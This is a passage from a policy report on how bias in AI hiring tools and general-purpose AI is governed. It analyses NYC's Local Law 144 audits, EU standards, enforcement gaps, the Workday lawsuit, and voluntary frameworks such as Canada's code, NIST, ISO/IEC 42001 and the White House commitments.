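Critics say this is a political and legal question, and that standards committees are the wrong bodies to answer it. Their members are mostly engineers and consultants, many sent by companies that will have to follow the standard. Unions and civil society groups can take part, but few can spare an expert for years of meetings. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that much of the Act's real rule-making would happen in these committees, which have little experience of fundamental rights.

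The scope of prEN 18283 gives the critics some support. It covers bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged by what those companies specified for the system. Read literally, this lets the companies decide which bias is a problem. The US hospital software, for example, did what its developer had specified, which was to predict costs. But the scope also refers to "the context of the AI Act", and the Act requires providers to look for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, whether or not they consider it unwanted. How far the standard protects people will depend on how its detailed requirements connect this duty to the companies' specifications.

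Defenders of the process reply that unless somebody turns the law into instructions, each provider will make up its own test. The Commission's formal request, quoted in *Standardised bias?*, also requires the standards to minimise risks to fundamental rights, and the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that doesn't. Following a standard is voluntary, the presumption can be rebutted, and an employer can still lose a discrimination case over a tool that complies with the standard.

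The fast track has sharpened the disagreement. According to the law firm CMS, critics think a smaller drafting group and fewer steps weaken the principle of consensus, while supporters point out that the public can still comment at the end. Public comment is a safeguard, but it comes after the main choices have been written into the draft.

A standard seems most defensible if it sets the procedure and leaves legislators and courts to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable. It could require a provider to name the groups it compared, report selection rates and error rates with their margins of error, and explain the gaps, without declaring that a ratio of 0.8 is fine. Setting the procedure would still involve some political choices, since the COMPAS dispute showed how much depends on the choice of measure. It would also give companies less certainty than they want. But if a committee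 chose a number, every provider could easily end up aiming for it, and European courts have avoided fixing one.

### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has audited the tool for bias within the past year. The city's rules specify what the auditor must calculate.

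If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample instead of a selection rate. The auditor does this for the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of the two, which makes 23 ratios. The auditor can leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data if they explain why. The audit must also give the number of people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown.

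The employer must publish a summary on the jobs section of its website, with the number of applicants, the rates, the ratios, the source of the data and the date it started using the tool. It must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and explain how to ask for another selection process, though the rules don't require it to offer one.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for bias audits. In the city's rules, one example of a properly completed audit covers a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". On that tool, 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women score above the median, so the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. Local Law 144 would let the employer publish these results and keep using the tool. Other discrimination law still applies, but a different city agency enforces it.

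Leaving out a pass mark is defensible. The example has only 12 Asian women and 16 Hispanic men, and a fixed limit of 0.8 would fail many fair tools on samples that small. It might also push employers to adjust scores by sex or race, which US law forbids. Publication could partly serve the same purpose as a pass mark by letting applicants and journalists challenge employers, but only if the published figures are meaningful.

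An audit based on the median score can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25, but the audit does not have to include that figure.

### What the published audits contain

For their 2025 study *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. The city keeps no central list, and some organisations had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

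At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is a weak sign of widespread adverse impact, because an audit with 23 ratios has 23 chances to include a low one, and some of the groups are tiny. When Gerchick and colleagues treated the results by sex, by race and by the two combined as separate sets, 23% of the sets had a ratio below 0.8. None of these sets compared men with women alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-White group did worse than a White group, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

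The data behind the ratios are a bigger problem. Under the rules, historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool, are preferred, and 75% of the reports used them. An employer may rely on records pooled from several employers if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool. A reader often can't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. Gerchick and colleagues also found identical results in reports posted by different employers, apparently from the same analysis.

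If there are too few historical records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. About 16% of the reports were based on test data. In some of them, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so with enough made-up applicants the ratio between any two groups' rates will be close to 1, whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. The rules require an explanation of how the test data were obtained, but they don't require the data to resemble real applicants.

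Basic facts were often missing as well. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use, which the law requires, in 86% of the audits, or the type of job, which the law does not require, in 62%. Only 13 of the 25 reports they found from 2023 were followed by another in 2024. The audit is supposed to be annual, but some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool.

### How much could the missing applicants matter?

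In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several there were more people with missing data than with complete data. The ratios leave these people out. To see how much difference they could make, Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds. If a group has a_app known applicants, of whom the tool selected a_sel, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate SR_a lies within:

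a_sel / (a_app + x) ≤ SR_a ≤ (a_sel + x) / (a_app + x)

The group's selection rate is lowest if all the unknown applicants belong to it and the tool rejected them all, and highest if they all belong to it and the tool selected them all. Dividing these two rates by the selection rate of the most selected group, which the method holds fixed, gives bounds on the impact ratio.

The city's other worked example shows the effect. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 White applicants (52%, the highest rate of any group), so the impact ratio is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. But the race or sex of another 250 people is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the Black selection rate would be between 27% (170 / 640), if the tool selected none of them, and 66% (420 / 640), if it selected them all. Dividing by 52% gives an impact ratio between 0.51 and 1.27, a range too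 wide to show whether the tool passes.

The range narrows if the auditor knows or assumes more:

| What the auditor knows or assumes about the 250 | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.51 | 1.27 |
| The tool selected 120 of them | 0.63 | 1.10 |
| They have the same ethnic mix as everyone else, so about 38 are Black | 0.77 | 0.94 |

The vendor can calculate the figure in the middle row without assuming anything about who the people are, by counting how many of them the tool selected. The law doesn't require audits to report this figure, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend it.

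In the audits that gave enough information, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if every applicant whose group was unknown belonged to the same group. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest. They emphasised the 70%, partly because previous research suggests that people who don't state their group differ from those who do. That is a fair reason to distrust the 28%, but the 70% still rests on an implausible assumption. Both figures show how often the published ratio can't rule out discrimination, not how many tools discriminate.

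### Averages that hide single jobs

Even with complete data, an audit can miss a disparity because the rules allow the auditor to combine different jobs. Suppose 500 Black and 500 White people apply for warehouse work, and another 500 of each apply for finance. The tool selects 60% of Black and 40% of White applicants for the warehouse, but 30% and 50% for finance. Across both jobs, it selects 45% of each group, so the impact ratio is 1. For finance alone, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.6.

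Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this kind of pattern in real records. They obtained 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022, all screened by pymetrics, a vendor whose models judge people by how they play short online games. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Every other racial group also passed. The vendor's researchers had earlier reported similar totals.

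Bommasani and colleagues then looked at each position separately, as US guidelines on discrimination do. Among positions with enough data, 17.6% had an impact ratio for Black applicants that was both below 0.8 and statistically significant. After a correction for the number of tests, 10.6% still did. About 26% of all applications from Black applicants went to positions that adversely affected them. These disparities appeared even though the vendor tries to remove bias from each model before use.

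The main weakness is again missing data, since about 60% of applicants did not state their race. The records also end before New York's law took effect, and pymetrics changed owners in 2022, so today's tools may behave differently. Even so, any audit that reports only totals can miss this kind of bias.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026) makes a similar argument about stages of hiring instead of jobs. The audit followed people at Barcelona's public employment agency from registration through the choice of keywords, the software's filter, manual shortlisting and the employer's decision. A check of overall hiring rates by sex would have found no discrimination, but the full audit found five disparities across these stages. The paper calls such gaps "the rule, not the exception", but one agency is limited evidence for such a general claim.

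### The employers that published nothing

Most employers have not posted an audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers for a study published in 2024 and found audits on only 5%, according to *Applied and Filtered*. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although an industry report says that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants.

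This doesn't prove that the others broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a written test 30% each, needs an audit, but one that weights all three equally doesn't. Nobody outside the company can see the weights, so Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that silence could be either a violation or an exemption.

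According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the earlier study, 96% of its 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. This is compatible with their own finding that 53% of audits had at least one low ratio, because each audit can report many ratios. If each ratio had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, an audit with 20 of them would have a 56% chance of including at least one. The published ratios also probably make the tools look fairer overall than they are, because an employer that gets a bad result can give the tool less weight or stop using it, and then has nothing to publish. Some of that would be the law working as intended, since a bad tool would lose influence, but it still makes the public audits a poor sample of the tools in use.

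### One problem or seventeen?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it examined. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

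Nobody has tested the 17 possible violations in a hearing. They concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies posted results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Even so, a difference of one to 17 on the same material is hard to explain by strictness alone. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

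The choice of companies is more troubling than their number. Timko and Schmidt explain that all 32 came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit, so the review covered only companies that had at least tried to comply.

For the rest, the department waited for complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

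The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, review audits more carefully and monitor whether employers renew them each year. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, to research why it received so few of them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

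No fine under the law seems to have become public since then. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action, and *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, August 2026) mentions none. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for a year could in theory cost nearly $550,000. But fines of that size will do little to deter a company that thinks it has almost no chance of being caught.

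This may change. The department has had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, since early 2026, along with more money and staff and a research and analytics division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The rules on audits appear unchanged, though City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The EEOC's decision to drop the four-fifths rule doesn't remove the duty to calculate the impact ratio, because the city's rules define that ratio separately.

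Connecticut's SB 5, which applies to hiring tools from October 2027, borrows from New York City's law but requires notices instead of audits. Notices are cheaper and harder to get wrong, but an applicant can't tell from one whether the tool treats people like them worse.

### Who checks the auditors?

New York's rules exclude auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. They also exclude anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a financial interest in either. This second restriction applies only during the audit, so an auditor may hope for a consulting contract from the same vendor afterwards. The company being audited, or its vendor, chooses and pays the auditor, and in the city's example the vendor also supplies the data.

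The law leaves much of the method to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify how the auditor should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An auditor who asks for more than the minimum may lose the job to one who doesn't. Some auditors want a higher standard. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for an audit firm, describe the law's tests as a minimum and discuss its limitations, including unreliable data and the choice of groups. Audit firms stand to gain from tougher audits, but their criticism may still be valid.

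Gerchick and colleagues counted only 11 auditors, three of which produced more than half of the reports. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed", even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Readers can therefore learn very little from a published pass. The lack of published failures doesn't prove that the auditor is lenient, because a client whose tool fails has good reason not to use it or publish the result.

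Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, because companies pay their own auditors. Governments regulate financial auditors through licences, professional standards and inspections, but AI auditing has few of these safeguards. Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed some. As introduced, AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, a way to report their misconduct, and limits on auditors taking jobs with companies they had audited. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and that certification help developers defend themselves against some lawsuits.

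A register seems clearly worthwhile, since it costs little and would make it harder for a firm to hide a record of poor audits. Legal protection for certified systems is riskier. It would give developers a strong reason both to seek certification and to choose the most lenient certifier, so certifiers would need much closer supervision than New York has managed. Gerchick and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors and banning companies from shopping around for a favourable opinion. Alternatively, the regulator could assign the auditor and collect the fee from the company, which would remove most of the auditor's incentive to please the client.

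### Lawsuits as a check after the fact

If audits miss discrimination, the people it harms can still sue. In the most important US case, *Mobley v. Workday*, a Black job seeker named Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers that used its software had rejected him for more than 100 positions. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability, which Workday denies.

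The judge allowed the case to continue even though Workday was not the employer, which would normally have been a good defence. She reasoned that Workday does screening that its customers would otherwise do themselves, and could therefore be liable under federal discrimination law. In May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. By June 2026 the case included more plaintiffs and claims under California law, according to *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026). No court seems to have decided yet whether the software discriminates.

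Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), says that employers stay responsible for the outcome even when claims against vendors go ahead. That gives an employer a reason to ask its vendor for separate results for each job, because a court is likely to look at the job the person applied for, and an average over all the vendor's customers would be a weak defence.

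Lawsuits can cover kinds of discrimination that New York's audits leave out. Local Law 144 covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability, which are central to Mobley's case. A court can order a company to hand over internal records, while an auditor has to work with what the client provides. A court can also award damages, and the threat of that may influence companies that haven't been sued.

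However, few rejected applicants have the evidence to bring such a case. Burrows calls traditional civil rights law one of the few existing tools for holding employers accountable for automated systems. Private plaintiffs can still use it despite the federal retreat from disparate impact, but federal agencies will give them less help investigating and paying for a case.

The prospect of a lawsuit can also discourage monitoring, since a company's own tests may become evidence against it. Some states try to reverse this incentive. Cunningham and Witt explain that under Connecticut's new law, courts may consider an employer's efforts to test for bias. This should help an employer that tested carefully and acted on the results more than one that found a problem and did nothing about it.

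Lawsuits are also slow. Mobley's has already lasted almost four years, and the vendor can change its models many times in that time. A similar case in the EU could lose evidence if the deployer kept its logs for only the six-month minimum.

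## What do voluntary frameworks ask for, and who checks?

Voluntary frameworks cover many of the same practices as the laws. They call for developers to manage the quality of their training data, in most cases with attention to bias, and for someone to monitor the system after release. But they set no limit on how much bias may remain, and most of them leave each company to judge whether it has met its commitments. Outside researchers who have tried to check could score only what companies chose to publish.

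### What the verbs commit a company to

Canada's code for generative AI shows how much can depend on a verb. The government launched it in September 2023 for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) describes its measures as ones that organisations "are encouraged to apply", but those that sign commit to adopting them. ISED (2023), Canada's industry department, divides the code's 18 measures between developers and "managers", who put a system into operation and are roughly what EU law calls deployers. Three of the measures matter most here:

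- Developers "assess and curate" training datasets to manage data quality and potential biases.
- Managers "monitor" the system for harmful uses or impacts after release, and inform the developer or restrict use as needed.
- Developers "maintain a database" of reported incidents and provide updates as needed.

A developer that finds only a tenth of the CVs in its data came from women has assessed the data. To curate the data, it must also decide what to add, remove or keep, although the code doesn't specify what the result should look like. Monitoring means that a manager keeps looking for harm, but an outsider who hears nothing can't tell whether the manager found none or never looked. The duty to maintain a database is the easiest of the three to verify, because it leaves a record.

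The code's measures on bias apply only to developers, and the one on testing for biased output applies only before release. The code asks managers to watch for "harmful uses or impacts", which could include discrimination, but no measure tells them to compare the system's effects on different groups. One of the code's stated outcomes is that organisations assess fairness at different phases of development and deployment, but no measure assigns this work to anyone once the system is in use.

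NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, applies to all kinds of AI. It lists outcomes for organisations to aim for under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome under "measure" is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. A company that found severe bias and documented it would meet that outcome, though under "manage" it should then decide how to respond. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI is more specific. It suggests just over 200 actions, including one to "review, document, and measure" sources of bias in training data.

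ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. The organisation must define its own data quality requirements and ensure that its data meet them. The standard's guidance advises it to consider bias, but the organisation can still choose requirements that are easy to meet.

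The G7's Hiroshima Process code, agreed in October 2023, encourages developers of advanced AI to manage data quality in order to "mitigate" harmful biases. This is stronger than "assess" because mitigating a bias means reducing it, though any reduction would count. Australia's 2024 Voluntary AI Safety Standard had ten "guardrails", including one on data quality and provenance. In October 2025 the government replaced it with shorter guidance with six practices.

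| Framework | Training data | After release | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's code | "Assess and curate" | "Monitor"; "maintain a database" of incidents | Nobody named |
| NIST's framework and profile | "Evaluate" bias and "document" the results; "review, document, and measure" its sources | "Monitor" behaviour in production | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | "Define and document" quality requirements, and "ensure" that data meet them | Monitor the system and its performance | A certification body, if the organisation hires one |
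| G7 code | Manage data quality to "mitigate" harmful biases | "Monitor" for incidents, emerging risks and misuse | Nobody, but the OECD publishes companies' own reports |
| Australia's guidance | Manage data quality and provenance (2024 standard) | "Test and monitor" (2025 guidance) | Nobody |

### Stopgaps that outlived their laws

Canada meant its code to be temporary. In the first version of the *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2023), ISED told firms to apply the measures "in advance of binding regulation" under a planned Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill containing that act lapsed when Parliament closed ahead of the 2025 election, according to MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*. The code no longer includes the phrase. The law firm Miller Thomson reads the national AI strategy of June 2026 as confirming that the government isn't considering a comprehensive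 AI law for now.

The code is still in place. The OECD's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, listed it in July 2026. But it seems to have stopped growing. It had 14 signatories in early November 2023 and 46 by March 2025, when six organisations joined, according to National Law Review. In June 2026 it still had 46. The code's introduction gives ChatGPT and Midjourney as examples of the systems it is about, but neither OpenAI nor Midjourney has signed it, and nor have Google, Microsoft, Meta or Anthropic. The signatories do include Workday, the defendant in the hiring lawsuit described earlier.

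Australia's government had proposed mandatory guardrails alongside the voluntary ones but dropped the proposal in December 2025. In the US, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. The recommendation doesn't directly affect the passages on measuring bias, but a company that relies on those passages can't assume they won't change.

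Canada may now strengthen its checks rather than the duties themselves. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) promises a "Canada Trusted AI Certification program" to help people identify trustworthy products, and funding for standards-based testing and certification. The Government of Canada (2026) also consulted the public from July to September on AI transparency, including how to track serious incidents. The certificate's usefulness will depend on whether it covers a product's results or only the maker's procedures.

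### Five forms of checking

The frameworks differ more in how anyone checks them than in what they ask for. From weakest to strongest, the usual forms are:

| Form | Example | What the checker sees |
|---|---|---|
| None | Canada's code; NIST's framework | Nothing |
| Self-report | A company's web page about its pledges | Whatever the company selects |
| Published report in a common format | The OECD's questionnaire on the G7 code | The company's answers to fixed questions |
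| Outside scoring | University indices | Public documents |
| Certification | ISO/IEC 42001 | Internal records and staff |

Even a self-report can be useful if it is complete. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) praise a page where Anthropic lists each of its commitments and what it has done about them. They found other companies' accounts less convincing. Salesforce, for example, cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but didn't say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

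The OECD opened its questionnaire for the G7 code in February 2025, and about 20 organisations answered in the first round. The common format makes it harder for a company to skip a difficult question and lets readers compare companies' answers on topics such as data quality. The OECD doesn't audit the practices they describe.

The top two forms could arguably swap places. A certifier sees far more than an academic who reads public documents, but the company chooses and pays the certifier, as with New York's bias auditors. An academic can publish a bad score without the company's consent, while a company that fails a certification audit has no reason to announce it.

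### What a management-system certificate shows

To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an organisation hires a certification body, whose auditors read the organisation's policies, interview its staff and sample its records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The organisation decides which of its activities the certificate covers and can leave out some of the standard's listed controls if it justifies doing so.

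Suppose the provider of the interview tool has a procedure for comparing selection rates every quarter. In March, the comparison shows that the tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women. The team records the gap, and a senior manager reviews it and decides that the tool can stay on sale while the team investigates. An auditor who reads the minutes could reasonably conclude that the management system works, although the gap remains. The auditor would have more reason to object if the team had skipped the comparison, even if the tool were fair.

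A certificate therefore shows that a process exists and that staff follow it, at least in the records the auditor sampled. This is useful because many failures are organisational. For example, a competent auditor should notice when a team and its legal department each assume the other is responsible, as in one of the European interviews described earlier. But a buyer who wants to know whether the tool is fair still has to ask for the selection rates, and should also check that the certificate covers the product being sold.

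A certificate probably shows less for chatbots. Ziosi and colleagues find that the safety practices now emerging for the most capable models don't fully match established risk management and may undermine it. An auditor trained in the established methods may not know what good practice looks like at a company developing these models.

### Scoring companies on their White House pledges

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and trust. The Biden administration's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but nobody withdrew the commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and looked for evidence in material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator.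 They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%.

None of the 30 indicators behind these totals covers checking training data for bias or monitoring a released system for harm. The closest indicator on bias is whether the company reported on societal risks such as fairness and bias, which seven of the 16 did. The closest on harm after release are two about rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses. Companies averaged 34% on those two, and eight scored zero.

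Bias is also missing from the actions listed under the commitment on research, and therefore from the indicators, although the commitment's title includes "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination". The listed actions cover safety research, privacy, children, and trust and safety teams. Adobe's research on fairness fits the title, but it earned no point because the researchers did not count it as AI safety research.

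Some points were also very easy to get. Anthropic's models produced no images or sound, so it received all four points for labelling AI-generated images and sound, which was as many points as Apple scored in total.

The scores reflect only the conduct that companies disclosed. Just one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the others privately and score zero on them. Companies could also earn points despite falling short in practice. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. Wang, Huang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the pledges were too vague to justify a stricter test.

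The study also cannot show whether signing changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and the researchers suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the pledges better. If so, the White House pledges mostly committed companies to what they were already doing.

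### What the transparency index covers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. Seven submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

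The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) updated the indicators, made several of them harder to meet and scored some companies for the first time. Some companies did become more secretive, though. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, published its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

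Twenty of the indicators concern data, including where it came from, how the developer processed it, which languages it contains and whether outsiders can access it. None covers whether the developer looked for bias, although a developer that filtered its data for bias could mention this when explaining why it processed the data. Seven more indicators concern monitoring after release, such as whether the company discloses misuse incidents and summarises user feedback, but none of them covers whether the model treats groups of people differently in use.

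Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and their models' use and economic effects. A company with a near-perfect score would give outsiders much of the information needed to check for bias, such as the make-up of its training data, but most companies score far lower. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve many of these disclosures, and suggest that governments consider intervening.

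A company's rank depends heavily on which indicators a study uses. OpenAI came first in the White House study, but in the index it belongs to a middle group that averaged 36. IBM scored 53% on its White House pledges and 95 in the index. The two studies cover different periods, but they share two researchers and a similar method, so the choice of indicators probably explains much of the difference. Scores also depend on effort, since companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. A buyer would need to check the individual indicators behind a high transparency score before drawing any conclusion about bias.

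### A prototype that checks process and results

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for outsiders to assess both an organisation's procedures and its system's outputs. The assessment would take place throughout the system's life and aim to improve the system as well as find fault with it. The paper calls this "assurance", a term borrowed from accounting. It observes that NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are mainly meant for internal use, while audits tend to look at a finished system's outputs.

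Their prototype has four parts:

1. A table of who is responsible for what at each stage, from the decision to build the system to monitoring it in use.
2. Interview questions for everyone involved, including users and the people whom the system affects.
3. A scoring grid that compares both the process and its results with best practice.
4. A template for the final report, with recommendations.

An assessor of the interview tool would ask who decided that "hired and kept for a year" was a good label, and examine the selection rates. Of these two checks, New York's bias audit includes only the selection rates, and a certificate might include only the decision about the label.

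Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and on one that helps a government agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the method is usable and finds problems specific to each system, and that it needs to be flexible and well timed. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the people who designed the method also ran both trials, and six interviews can't show how well it would work when used by a busy assessor with a paying client. The researchers accept that they have not shown that a better process leads to better results, which would take a long study of many systems.

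Their definition of "third party" is also weak, because it covers anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this could include another department of the same company, which New York's rules on independent auditors would exclude.

### The EU code, where only the signature is optional

Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, but the AI Act's duties for such models apply whether or not they sign. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

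Signing has practical advantages. The company knows in advance what evidence the Commission expects, and the Commission can take its commitments into account when setting a fine. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, so a signatory that ignores the code risks enforcement action as well as embarrassment.

The code is much weaker on bias than on catastrophic risks. Its documentation form has a space for the methods, if any, that the developer used to address identifiable biases in the training data. A developer that used none can say so and still complete the form. The chapter on safety and security requires monitoring after release and access for independent evaluators, but only for the most capable models. The four risks it singles out are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider other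 risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so the chapter could cover discrimination on a large enough scale, but probably not a chatbot that gives slightly worse career advice to women.

Signatories scored slightly higher than other companies on the transparency index, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as their usage policies. This is weak evidence that the code works, since more open companies may be more willing to sign.

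### Is a promise without a penalty worth having?

The best argument for voluntary frameworks is that they can be introduced faster than laws. Canada began consulting on its code in early August 2023 and launched it less than two months later, on 27 September. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers, describes the code as a response to an urgent need for guardrails after ChatGPT appeared. By contrast, the EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's main duties for hiring tools will not apply until December 2027.

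Flexibility is another good argument for voluntary frameworks, particularly where nobody yet knows the best method. Companies can try different approaches, and one set of practices can serve in several countries with different legal systems. Today's bias benchmarks predict a chatbot's behaviour poorly, so a law that had mandated one of them in 2023 would now require companies to use a poor test.

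Voluntary frameworks can also lead to law, or gain legal force from it. A Texas statute in force since January 2026 gives companies a possible defence if they substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. Wan and colleagues report that the first edition of their index contributed to the EU AI Act's transparency requirements. But voluntary frameworks don't reliably lead to law, as Canada and Australia show, and a voluntary code may even make a law seem less urgent.

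A company that breaks a voluntary promise usually faces no penalty. It can implement half of the measures, or none, and still benefit from announcing them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Google released the documentation for its Gemini 2.5 model significantly late, which led British lawmakers to question the company about its public commitments. That is about as severe as the consequences get. Companies with good intentions can struggle too, because voluntary measures rarely change what their suppliers do. A start-up that wants to check its hiring tool for bias can't make its language model's supplier reveal anything about the training data, even if both have signed a code.

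The case for flexibility is a reason to let developers choose their methods, but it doesn't justify leaving out the evidence. Wang, Huang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them, vary by company role, and require each signatory to report publicly, for example six months after signing. These changes don't require a statute. Canada could keep the words "assess and curate" and add that each developer must publish which groups it compared, what it found and what it changed. This promise would also be easier to enforce, because a regulator or customer can show that a specific claim was false but would find it very hard to prove that a company failed to "manage" potential biases.
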